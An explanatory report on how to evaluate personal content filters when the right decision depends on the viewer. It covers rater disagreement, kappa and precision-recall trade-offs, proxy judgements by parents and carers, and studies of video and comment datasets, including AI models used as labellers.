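# Evaluating AI content filters when appropriateness depends on the person and the context

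## Why a personal content filter has no single answer key

A content filter decides whether to show, hide, flag or alter an item such as a video, a post or a comment. Many online filters enforce the platform's categories of harmful content in the same way for every user. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) calls this arrangement a "common boundary". Such a boundary is easy to enforce and keeps decisions consistent, but it leaves up material that some people find harmful and takes down material that others think harmless.

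Age bands set a separate limit for each age group. YouTube Kids, YouTube's separate app for children, has settings for ages 4 and under, 5 to 8, and 9 to 12. On the main site, parents who supervise a child's account can pick "Explore" (roughly 9 and up), "Explore more" (13 and up) or "Most of YouTube". YouTube's automated systems sort videos into these settings under policies that broadly follow film and television ratings. Instagram puts users under 18 into a 13+ setting by default, and parents can choose a stricter setting or permit a looser one. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) introduced the stricter setting with the remark that "every family is different", but a short menu of ready-made settings accommodates few of those differences.

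A personal filter is meant to follow one person's or one family's values and circumstances. *Compass* (2026), for example, filters video feeds according to what users say they want to "See More" of and what they want to "Avoid". In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) built a filter for hateful comments that learns from each user's flags how much insult, violence or disrespect that user will tolerate.

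Developers can't test a personal filter against one list of correct answers, as they can an ordinary filter, because the same decision can be right for one user and wrong for another.

### The usual measures

Evaluators call the list of correct answers the ground truth. They usually get it from raters, people who judge items for a dataset or study. Several raters judge each item, and their most common answer becomes its majority label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out, however, that the true value for an item may be unknown or contested, so researchers use stand-ins, such as expert labels or agreement among raters.

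Once a ground truth is in place, the scoring is simple arithmetic. A false positive is an item that the filter hides and the ground truth marks as acceptable; for a content filter this is over-blocking. A false negative is an item that the filter shows and the ground truth marks as unacceptable, which is under-blocking. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the ground truth. Precision is the share of hidden items that deserved hiding, and recall is the share of items deserving hiding that the filter did hide:

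precision = correctly hidden ÷ everything hidden

recall = correctly hidden ÷ everything that deserved hiding

Accuracy alone can make a filter look much better than it is. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* gives the standard example of a system that never flags anything, which is useless but still 99% accurate if only 1% of items are bad.

Most filters give each item a score and hide items that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce over-blocking and increase under-blocking, and lowering it does the reverse, so there is usually a trade-off between precision and recall, as Google's machine-learning course explains. ROC AUC measures a filter's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen item that should be hidden higher than a randomly chosen item that should not. A perfect filter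 gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so two filters that rank the items identically get the same ROC AUC, as Stanford's course notes illustrate with a pair of models.

Deciding how much harmless content a filter may hide in order to catch more harmful content requires a judgement about the people who use it. In a test by Gajewska and colleagues, the filter caught 750 of the 752 comments that counted as hateful but wrongly hid 311 neutral ones, about a third of the neutral comments. They defend this balance by arguing that exposure to unwanted harmful content is typically worse for a user than an overcautious filter. That is probably right for someone who receives a lot of abuse, but a teenager looking for a video about puberty might weigh the two mistakes differently.

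The definition of every measure in this list uses the word "deserve" or an equivalent, so none of them can be calculated until somebody has decided what each item deserves.

### Hospital videos and three families

Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan (2026), in *SafeScreen*, a project that screens online videos for vulnerable viewers, use a request for "videos about hospitals" to show that content alone does not determine whether a video is appropriate. Such videos may comfort a former nurse who lives with dementia but distress a child recovering from surgery. They therefore define safety as a relation between the content, the characteristics of the person and the context of viewing. Age bands and medical categories do not capture this relation. Zhao and colleagues stress that two people with the same diagnosis can react to the same video in opposite ways.

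The answer key for an ordinary filter has one entry per video, but a personal filter needs one for each combination of video, person and situation. A thousand videos, a thousand viewers and ten situations per viewer would require ten million entries, which nobody is going to fill in. The right answer can also depend on what the person has just watched. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) describes a test of limits on posts about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety, which Meta considers helpful in themselves but wants to balance with other material. The tenth such post in a row may be a bad choice even if it is identical to the first.

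In an invented example, three families judge four videos. Family B has a child just home from an operation. Family C lived through an earthquake and does not mind swearing or stunts. All three use the same filter, which hides any video that scores above 0.5.

| Video | Filter's score | Filter's decision | Family A | Family B | Family C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of a children's hospital | 0.3 | show | show | hide | show | show |
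| Skateboard stunts | 0.7 | hide | hide | hide | show | hide |
| News report on an earthquake | 0.4 | show | show | show | hide | show |
| Comedy sketch with swearing | 0.9 | hide | hide | hide | show | hide |

Against the majority label the filter is perfect. Against the families, one at a time, it is perfect only for Family A:

| Measure | Majority label | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
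| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| ROC AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For Family C, the filter hides two videos the family would like to watch and shows the one it dreads. Across all twelve combinations of family and video, the filter is right eight times, or 67%. No filter that treats the three families alike can do better, because the families split two to one on every video. A filter that served Family C perfectly would score 25% against the majority label, so an evaluator who trusted that label would reject it.

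An adjustable strictness setting does not fix this. At any threshold, the filter is at most 75% accurate for Family B and for Family C, and it reaches 75% for Family C only by hiding nothing, not even the earthquake report. YouTube's age settings have the same limitation, since "Explore more" includes everything in "Explore" and more. Families B and C want different things blocked than the majority does, and a scale that only controls how much is blocked cannot accommodate that.

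Real data show a similar gap. Gajewska and colleagues measured how well different filters matched the individual labels of 100 people, who had each rated 10 to 25 comments for hatefulness. They scored the filters by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives hateful and neutral comments equal weight. A universal filter scored 61.8%. The same language model scored 74.5% when given a profile of each person's sensitivities, and a more elaborate version with several cooperating AI agents scored 81.5%. The profiles are rough because each person labelled so few comments, but the 12.7-point gain from adding them suggests that much of the universal filter's apparent error was disagreement between people.

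Some of the figures that platforms publish also rely on majority labels. Meta reports that parents have rated more than 15 million pieces of content, and that in an April 2026 survey, fewer than 2% of the posts were judged inappropriate for teenagers by most parents. A post that 45% of parents would hide counts as acceptable in that figure, so it doesn't show whether the overall level of objection is trivial or considerable.

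### Where disagreement comes from

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement between raters. Writing about natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of text, they trace disagreement to the rater, the item and the context. Using the majority label would be a sensible fix if carelessness were the only cause.

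Raters' judgements reflect their own opinions and values. Age, gender and culture explain some of the differences between raters, but Basile and colleagues argue that no such variable captures how a particular person judges. *Beyond Consensus*, a later survey of the field (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. This is a problem for filters that rely only on demographic groups.

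Items can be ambiguous, as jokes and political speech often are, and some have more than one correct label. Context also matters, because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day or in another state of mind. Raters seldom learn where an item came from or what their labels are for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews evidence that information about a writer's likely race or dialect changes judgements of hate speech, and it cites a survey in which more than half of raters wanted more context. Two raters who aren't told whether a video is for a six-year-old or a grandfather may guess differently.

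Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", meaning differences that remain plausible when everyone is doing their best. She accepts that a single ground truth makes sense for a question like whether a picture contains a bird, but thinks it often does not for a question like whether a comment is toxic. Basile and colleagues had counted attention slips under context, but Plank's distinction is more useful for testing a personal filter, because a parent would want a label corrected if they had pressed the wrong button, but not if they had chosen it because they dislike stunt videos.

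A rater's mistake and a sincere minority opinion look the same in a spreadsheet, so telling them apart takes extra work. The raters in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective readings, and cases where every answer was correct. They had initially agreed exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and set aside the cases where every answer was correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the raters usually accepted the other reading as valid. Individual raters are also inconsistent, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters changed their answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A filter tested against one person's labels will therefore lose some marks because that person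 labels inconsistently.

### Asking for a rule or asking for a view

Dataset makers can influence how much raters disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply a written rule even if they disagree with it, from descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own view. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group was asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group was asked the prescriptive question but had only a short definition.

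On average, pairs of raters in the prescriptive group agreed on 93.7% of posts, against 73.9% in the descriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15. The control group, which received only a brief definition, agreed no more often than the descriptive group, and Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own opinions. A parent who tells a filter "nothing too scary" has given it about as much instruction as the control group had, and two conscientious raters checking the filter's work could easily disagree about what the parent meant.

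Prescriptive labelling is the right choice when the filter has to enforce a known policy. A platform that bans a category of content needs to learn whether its filter applies the ban, and in that case disagreement between raters indicates a mistake or a gap in the rules. For example, when the safety firm Alice tested Instagram's teen settings for Meta, it found videos of "car surfing", a new craze that Meta's policies did not yet cover, although they already restricted "subway surfing". Under a prescriptive key, showing those videos to teenagers did not count as a filter error until Meta rewrote the policy.

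Descriptive labelling suits studies of what people think, and it is the natural choice for a personal filter meant to match its user's opinion. Agreement between raters does not give an easy check on quality here, because low agreement may reflect sincere differences or sloppy work. Both methods can also be used for one person. If a carer writes down in detail that a man with dementia must not hear sudden loud noises, trained raters can apply that rule to a thousand videos and may agree closely. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but they would have no way of knowing whether it is a good rule for him.

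### Whose judgement counts

An adult filtering her own feed is the obvious judge of what is appropriate for her. For children and people with dementia, someone else often sets the filter, and that person may disagree with the viewer. In *YouthCare*, a project on a video filter that parents and children configure together, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) note that the appropriateness of the selected videos is hard to assess because it often depends on personal judgement and context.

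Research on dementia care gives some idea of how far carers and the people they care for can diverge. It covers quality of life rather than videos, but the problem is similar. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, a study of 1,330 cases, people with dementia rated their own quality of life at 33.2 points on average, while their carers rated it at 29.8, and agreement between the two was poor. Asking a second carer may not help. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* found little agreement between relatives and care-home staff, and no basis for calling either more or less accurate than the person's own rating.

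The wording of the question also matters. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes asking a carer how the patient would answer from asking for the carer's own opinion. For a filter, the two questions might be "would your mother like this video?" and "do you think your mother ought to watch it?" One daughter could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second, so nobody can interpret the answer key unless the evaluator records which question she was asked.

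Experts may know more than a family about what a film contains and what children of a given age can usually handle, but they have never met the child. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, has expert reviewers rate titles for ages 2 to 18, yet its guide *How We Rate and Review* notes that "What's scary for one kid is another kid's biggest thrill." The public, consulted through surveys like Meta's, knows even less about the individual case. Its opinion carries more weight on the minimum that a platform should enforce for everyone. Gajewska and colleagues want platforms to keep that duty and personal settings to decide only the cases that depend heavily on context. A filter built this way needs a common answer key for the minimum and a personal one for the rest.

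Even a filter that predicts a child's reaction perfectly can fail the child's parent. The parent may forbid a film that the child would enjoy and come to no harm from, and many people would say that the parent is entitled to do so.

### Wishes, regret and harm

Even one adult judging only for herself can produce several answer keys. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured two of them in young adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, interacting as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or none. A filter that removed this news would match the person's coin allocation but not their engagement.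 In its evaluation, *Compass* separately reports the share of watched videos that match a user's stated preferences and the share of viewing time those videos take up.

A third answer is regret, which *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats as the user's own comparison, in retrospect, between what happened and what could have happened, rather than their mood at the time. Viewing time is a poor guide to regret. In earlier research that the paper describes, covering 86,402 sessions of app use, the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt, but whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did. The same person could therefore judge the same video differently on the same day, depending on why they opened the app. People can regret a video they watched, but they can hardly regret one that a filter hid without their knowledge, so an answer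 key based on regret will detect under-blocking and miss most over-blocking.

None of these reliably indicates harm. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask for workout videos, enjoy them, regret nothing and get worse. Someone else might regret an evening of cat videos that did him no harm. To build an answer key based on harm, researchers would have to follow people's health over weeks or months and compare them with similar people who had seen something else. Even then, they would struggle to trace a change to any single video.

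## Video datasets with one agreed label per item

Much of the research on video filters gives each video one label that applies to everybody, which settles whose judgement counts before any scoring starts. Researchers define a set of categories, such as "suitable" and "disturbing", have a few raters label each video, and keep the majority label. If there is no majority, they drop the video or have the raters discuss it until they agree, which is called adjudication.

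### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers usually report how well the raters agreed before merging their labels. The plain percentage is misleading when most videos are harmless, because two people who flag hardly anything will agree on most videos whatever they think of the rest. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two raters watch the same 100 videos, each flags 10, and they agree on 88:

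| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 4 | 6 |
| Rater A passes | 6 | 84 |

If each rater flagged one video in ten at random, both would flag the same video 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. This is a fair summary of the table, where the raters agreed on only 4 of the 16 videos that either of them flagged. If each had flagged 50 videos and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.76. It is therefore hard to compare kappa values between datasets with very different shares of bad videos.

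The 12 disputed videos have no majority label. If the researchers drop them, only 4 of the remaining 88 videos are flagged, so a filter that never hides anything is 95% accurate.

### Videos for small children

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, studied videos that put familiar cartoon characters into violent or sexual scenes. They sorted about 5,000 videos into four categories: suitable for children aged 1 to 5, disturbing (aimed at those children but containing, for example, sexual hints or frightening scenes), restricted (unsuitable for anyone under 17) and irrelevant to small children. The same two researchers labelled every video, and one of 76 undergraduates, aged 20 to 24 and without special training, gave each video a third label. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.60 for all the raters, and kappa between the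 two researchers was 0.69. The team gave each video its majority label and left out the 4% of videos for which all three raters chose different labels.

Under this arrangement, a student could not change the label of any video on which the two researchers agreed, so the majority label was mostly their shared opinion.

The team's classifier matched 64.0% of the labels, and Papadamou and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to subjective labelling. Accuracy rose to 84.3% when they merged the four categories into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", but a classifier that passed everything would have scored 71.9%, because that share of the videos was labelled appropriate. The classifier is also dated, since it relied on titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics and did not process the video itself. A modern model tested on the same dataset would still be scored against the same labels, and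 the labelling criteria list injections among the frightening things that make a toddler's video disturbing. A cartoon meant to prepare a child for a vaccination could be labelled disturbing for that reason, while the team accepted Tom hitting Jerry as suitable.

*Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (Liu, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) examines the advertisements that accompany videos for children under six. To find suitable videos, five raters labelled ten from each candidate channel. If all ten were appropriate, the team accepted everything the channel had published. This produced 24,592 "appropriate" videos from 51 channels, though the raters had checked only about 2% of the videos.

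The five raters scored 0.96 on Bennett's S, another measure of agreement, which assumes that random guessers would use every category equally often. In the 100-video example above, S would be 0.76 and kappa is 0.33, so the 0.96 does not show that these raters agreed more than Papadamou's raters did. They also had an easier task, because the team found the channels by searching for terms such as "nursery rhymes".

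Each advertisement had only one rater. Two colleagues then checked samples and confirmed 97% of the labels for video advertisements and 97.5% for sidebar advertisements. A 3% error rate across all 3,517 video advertisements would mean about 105 wrong labels, which is a large number compared with the 160 video advertisements that Liu and colleagues found inappropriate. Some of the errors may have been harmless confusions between "appropriate" and "irrelevant".

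Khan, Qaisar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Malicious or Benign?* that asking raters whether a video is appropriate makes a dataset subjective. For their own dataset, MOB, they had one rater per clip answer questions about what could be seen and heard in ten-second clips from cartoons and video games, such as fast repetitive motion, scary or disgusting characters, screaming and gunshots. A clip with none of the listed features counted as benign. When another person relabelled a random sample, more than 90% of the answers matched. The team excluded 310 of the 1,875 clips because the dataset did not cover anime or live action.

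Short clips make the questions easier to answer, but each label then describes a clip rather than the whole video. The team took 594 clips from videos it expected to be benign and 1,281 from videos it expected to be malicious. The final dataset has 1,046 benign clips, so at least 452 of the clips from suspect videos were benign. A filter could label all of those clips correctly and still let through the videos they came from.

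Asking raters about features leaves them less discretion, though they can still disagree about what looks disgusting. Khan and colleagues themselves made the larger judgement that loud music or screaming makes a clip unsuitable for all children aged 1 to 5. They support it with psychological research, which is a reasonable basis for a general rule but provides little information about a particular child.

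Another option is to label a video's features and let viewers decide what to do about them. Solorio, Shafaei and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Considerations for the Creation of a Large Labelled Repository*, think questionable content depends too much on culture to have one narrow definition. They propose separate labels for dialogue, sound, soundtrack and picture, possibly with a severity scale, so that viewers can set their own thresholds. This design is promising for a personal filter because raters may agree that a scene contains blood even if they disagree about who should see it. But families can only filter by the features on the list. The proposed labels distinguish several kinds of violence and three kinds of humour besides sarcasm, but they don't cover hospitals or earthquakes, which Families B and C in the earlier example most wanted to avoid.

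### An AI labeller on TikTok

More recent projects use a small set of human labels to choose an AI model, which then labels far more videos than people could. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up accounts for invented users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled through TikTok's feed and, in a separate phase, also searched for terms such as "casino" and "blood" in the local language. Together they collected 36,971 videos.

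Two graduate students in each of France, Sweden and Italy, both native speakers of the country's language, labelled 100 videos as harmful or not harmful under 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines. The pairs agreed on 80.3% of the 300 videos. Kappa was 0.54 overall, with 0.42 in France, 0.48 in Sweden and 0.65 in Italy. Each pair then settled its disagreements in a joint session, resolving 59 across the three countries and leaving one label per video.

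Saffari and Pierri tested four AI models against these final labels, using different combinations of text, still frames and full video. Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight frames and text did best, with a kappa of 0.42. It matched the final label on 218 of 290 videos, missed 48 harmful ones and flagged 24 that the students had cleared.

Those 72 errors are hard to interpret because the students had disagreed on a fifth of the videos. In some cases the model may have agreed with the student who later changed their answer. That can explain at most 59 of the errors, so between 13 and 72 were on videos where both students had agreed from the start. Scoring the undisputed videos separately would narrow that range without extra labelling.

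Labelling errors also affect audit results. Based on the model's labels, Italy had the highest rates of harmful content at every age. When Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's precision and recall in each country, France had a higher rate than Italy among the 40-year-old accounts, at about 49% compared with 38%. The correction is uncertain because only about 20 of the 100 French reference videos were harmful.

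### Does rater agreement set a ceiling?

Saffari and Pierri treat the students' kappa as a ceiling on the model's score because, they argue, a model "cannot agree with the consensus better than the consensus agrees with itself". By that standard, Gemini achieved 69% to 74% of the maximum possible score, depending on the country. Agreement among annotators is not generally a ceiling on a model's score, although it is commonly treated as one in machine learning.

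If two raters each give the correct answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, then with two possible labels they agree 68% of the time (both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%). A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. They trained a simple model on the labels of two error-prone raters and compared its answers with each rater's labels on new items. The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's average kappa with the raters was about 0.35, because training had averaged out their random errors.

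The model usually kept its advantage when the raters had different thresholds, because its own threshold fell between theirs. It could lose the advantage when the raters' decisions depended on information that the model lacked. This could well happen with video, where a model may receive eight frames of a clip that a person watched in full.

The TikTok labels also show that annotator agreement is not a ceiling on model accuracy. The two students in each pair agreed on about 80% of videos. Each disagreement ended in favour of one of them, so if they kept the labels they agreed on, the average student matched the final labels on about 90% of videos, and a model could too.

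Low agreement is still a warning sign. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, models tended to score higher when raters agreed more (correlation 0.48). But a kappa of 0.42 between raters does not make 0.42 a perfect score for a model, and dividing the model's kappa by the raters' kappa is not enough to adjust for disagreement.

A filter can also match raters more often than they agree with each other and still be a poor personal filter. In the earlier example of three families, pairs of families agreed on a third of the videos on average. The filter matched the families' decisions 67% of the time, twice the supposed ceiling, but was wrong about three of Family C's four videos.

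### AI and professional moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professional reviewers at Zefr, the researchers' employer. Zefr helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unwanted content, a service called brand safety. The test used 1,500 videos, 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and models considered at most the first 60 seconds of each video.

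The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its cheaper Lite version, had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The human reviewers scored 0.98. Labelling all the videos cost $974 with human reviewers and $28 with the Lite model.

The two F1 scores measure different things. The reviewers' 0.98 comes from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their work, while the models were scored against an answer key made from the reviewers' own labels. When a reviewer made a mistake that nobody checked, a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. Levi and colleagues describe one mistake that the senior colleague did catch. A reviewer had decided that a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, did not belong under death and injury, but every model had said that it did. A fairer comparison would have new reviewers label the videos independently, then score their labels and the models' labels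 against the same key.

For comparison, the TikTok results give an F1 of 0.59, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than the models in the Zefr test. The samples differ in many ways, so the gap has no single explanation, but the questions put to the models probably matter a good deal. Zefr's models answered narrow questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a category. Gemini had to decide whether a video was harmful under any of 13 broad definitions.

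Even Zefr's labels only describe the video, and each advertiser decides whether it is appropriate. A distiller needs to avoid children's videos, while a toy company might pay extra to appear beside them, and both can use the same label to identify them.

### Official age ratings as an answer key

Film classification boards have better grounds for assigning a single label than two graduate students do. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films under published guidelines, which it updates every four to five years to keep up with public expectations in the UK. An answer key made from its old ratings will therefore gradually go out of date.

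Roseveare (2026), in *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*, reports that the board has begun using an AI tool to mark violence, nudity, strong language and other issues for human officers, who still decide the ratings. The BBFC says the tool allowed it to classify the whole catalogue in six months, a job that would otherwise have taken about 1,570 officer working days. During an early trial of a tool built with Amazon, the BBFC reported 80% accuracy at identifying content issues. A rating also depends on context, since a brief fight may be acceptable in a children's comedy but a similar one unacceptable in a realistic drama.

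*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine language models the subtitles of 1,012 films and asked for each film's official rating in ten countries, including the UK, Germany and the United States. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, giving the exact rating in 77.9% of cases, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 65.4%. The weakest model scored 34.1%. Subtitles omit the pictures and most of the sound, so the models had no direct evidence of, for example, a stabbing that no one mentions. They may also have seen the published ratings of well-known films during training, which could have raised their scores.

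In France, a rule that gave every film the most common rating would be right 72.0% of the time. The nine models averaged 31.6%, eight of them did worse than the rule, and 95.3% of their errors were too strict. In Brazil, where the most common rating covers only 31.0% of films, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 56.1% of the time. A filter tuned to one country's ratings board could block far too much by another country's standards.

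The models also predicted the minimum ages recommended by Common Sense Media. Gemini was within one year for 81.4% of films and GPT-5.6 Sol for 78.8%, but they tended to err in opposite directions. Gemini's age was too low for 50.6% of films and too high for 15.2%, while Sol's was too low for 20.6% and too high for 48.3%. For parents, Gemini's errors would mostly mean under-blocking and Sol's would mostly mean over-blocking. Evaluators who use age ratings as an answer key should report the direction of the errors as well as their size.

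### When one label is enough

A prescriptive answer key suits an AI system whose decisions have to be the same for everyone. A cinema can't give a film a different age limit for each customer, and a distributor has to be able to look up a film's legal rating. One such system is CLEARD, which produces age ratings for several countries from one viewing of a film. In 2025 Germany's film classification body, the FSK, was seeking official accreditation for CLEARD. The BBFC (2025), whose technology company developed it, said the aim was "legally backed ratings".

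A single label is also adequate for the minimum that a platform should enforce for everyone, such as keeping videos that encourage suicide away from children. Clear definitions also help. When Nayeem and colleagues asked models to find particular kinds of language in subtitles, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 99.6% for strong profanity and 39.7% for mild obscenity. A fixed answer key also makes it easier to compare many systems, and ranking nine models on the same thousand films required one.

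The main problem with using merged labels to test a personal filter is that they hide where people disagree. Papadamou's team removed videos that received three different labels, and the TikTok students resolved their disagreements through discussion. A personal filter could do better than a common one on many of these videos, but the test either leaves them out or marks one side as wrong. Keeping every rater's label would at least show which videos people disagreed on.

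The raters are also seldom the people who would use the filter. In these studies, most were students, researchers or professional reviewers, and no team chose raters for being parents. Parents would have disagreed too, but perhaps about different videos.

Finally, the labels rarely specify a viewer. Papadamou's categories at least refer to children aged 1 to 5, but the TikTok audit applied one definition of "harmful" to accounts aged 13 and 40, and its instructions to the AI model set protecting minors as the goal. Saffari and Pierri later separated material that TikTok bans for everyone from material it restricts to adults. The model labelled as harmful about 37% of the videos that Italian accounts aged 40 received while scrolling, and more than two-thirds of those were in categories that TikTok allows adults to watch.

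## Studies that keep every rater's judgement

A dataset with multi-rater labels has a row for every judgement rather than every item. Each row records the item, the rater and the answer. A second table usually describes the raters. Evaluators can use these rows to work out a majority label, and also to see who disagreed, about what, and whether a filter serves some raters worse than others. What they can learn depends on who the raters are, how many of them judge each item, how the researchers word the question, and what they record about each person. Most of this work concerns written comments rather than videos, probably because reading is quicker than watching.

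### A survey of 17,280 people

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 adults in the United States to judge 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, and offered a dollar for a task of 20 comments, which took a median of 13 minutes. Five people rated each comment, making 538,100 ratings in total, or about 31 per person, so some people must have done the task more than once.

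Raters said how toxic they personally found each comment, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and gave their reasons. They also said whether they would want to see that type of comment and whether it should be allowed online. Asking all three questions was a good decision because the answers differ. Raters wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments they had called at least slightly toxic, so toxicity ratings are a poor substitute for asking people what they want filtered. They thought that 70% of the comments they did not want to see should also not be allowed online. A personal filter could hide the other 30% from the people who don't want to see them, without removing them for everyone.

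The survey recorded age, gender, race, sexual orientation, education, religion, politics and parenthood. Raters also reported whether they had witnessed or been the target of toxic comments, but they answered those questions after the rating task, which may have influenced their answers.

At least two raters gave different ratings on 85% of the comments, though this includes small disagreements, such as one "slightly toxic" among four "not at all" ratings. If the ratings are scored from 0 to 4, the variance for a comment can reach 4.8, when two people choose "extremely" and three choose "not at all". The median variance was 0.8, equivalent to four "not at all" ratings and one "moderately toxic". Only 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3 or more.

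Kumar and colleagues also sought out contentious comments, using the Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. In a pilot with 800 comments, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments scored below 0.1, but only 65% of the time on those between 0.5 and 0.6. The team then took half of its final dataset from the range between 0.5 and 0.8. Raters would presumably disagree much less about comments from an ordinary feed.

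When all five raters gave a comment the same rating, it was almost always "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of comments, and the raters were unanimous on 28% of those. This comes to about 15% of all comments, which matches the total share with unanimous ratings. Even when all five considered a comment toxic, they ticked identical reasons only 0.4% of the time.

Some groups were more likely than others to rate a comment as at least moderately toxic. With other traits held constant, the odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.33 times as high for parents as for non-parents. Having been a target of toxic comments multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having only witnessed them multiplied the odds by 0.78. Odds ratios can make differences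 look larger than they are. If one group flags 20% of comments, a group with 1.64 times the odds flags 29%. That difference is real, but the two groups would still agree about most comments, and people within each group could still differ considerably.

### How many raters are enough?

Kumar and colleagues settled on five raters per comment after another pilot, in which 200 comments received ten ratings each. For each comment, they calculated the share of raters who considered it at least moderately toxic, then counted how many ratings it took for the running share to come within 10% of the final one. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%, and further ratings added little.

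The test is somewhat generous, because the final share includes the first five ratings and all comments must converge by the tenth. A bigger problem for personal filters is that the pilot measured how quickly raters reveal the average opinion. Finding minority opinions takes more people. If raters are drawn at random, the numbers are easy to work out:

| Share of people who would hide the item | Chance that none of five raters would hide it | Raters needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one who would |
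|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |

With only five raters per comment, one that a tenth of people would hide will look uncontroversial more often than not. Five raters can support conclusions about large groups, since the errors average out over thousands of comments, but they are too few to show much about how divided people are over any particular comment.

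### Did personal thresholds nearly double accuracy?

For the survey's best-known result, Kumar and colleagues treated Perspective as a filter that hides every comment scoring above a threshold, and compared its decisions with what each rater wanted to see. With one threshold for everybody, accuracy was 0.37. When they tuned the threshold separately for each person, average accuracy rose to 0.68, which they report as an 86% improvement. This improvement does not hold up well as evidence for personal filters.

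The 86% gain is relative to the baseline accuracy, and the absolute gain is 31 percentage points. The baseline is below the 50% that a coin toss would achieve because Kumar and colleagues chose the shared threshold with the highest F1 score, which doesn't count comments that were correctly shown. The resulting filter hid far too much. Its precision was 0.35, so raters would have accepted 65% of the comments it hid.

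Switching that filter off would correct 65% of its decisions to hide and make the other 35% wrong, a net gain of 0.3 correct decisions per hidden comment. Thresholds between 0.18 and 0.49 all did equally well on F1 and, given the mix of scores in the dataset, would hide between 66% and 91% of comments. A filter that hid nothing would therefore have had an accuracy of about 0.57 to 0.64. Personal thresholds, at 0.68, were 4 to 11 points more accurate. This estimate is rough, and it may be unfair to the personal thresholds, which were also chosen for F1 and might have scored higher if chosen for accuracy.

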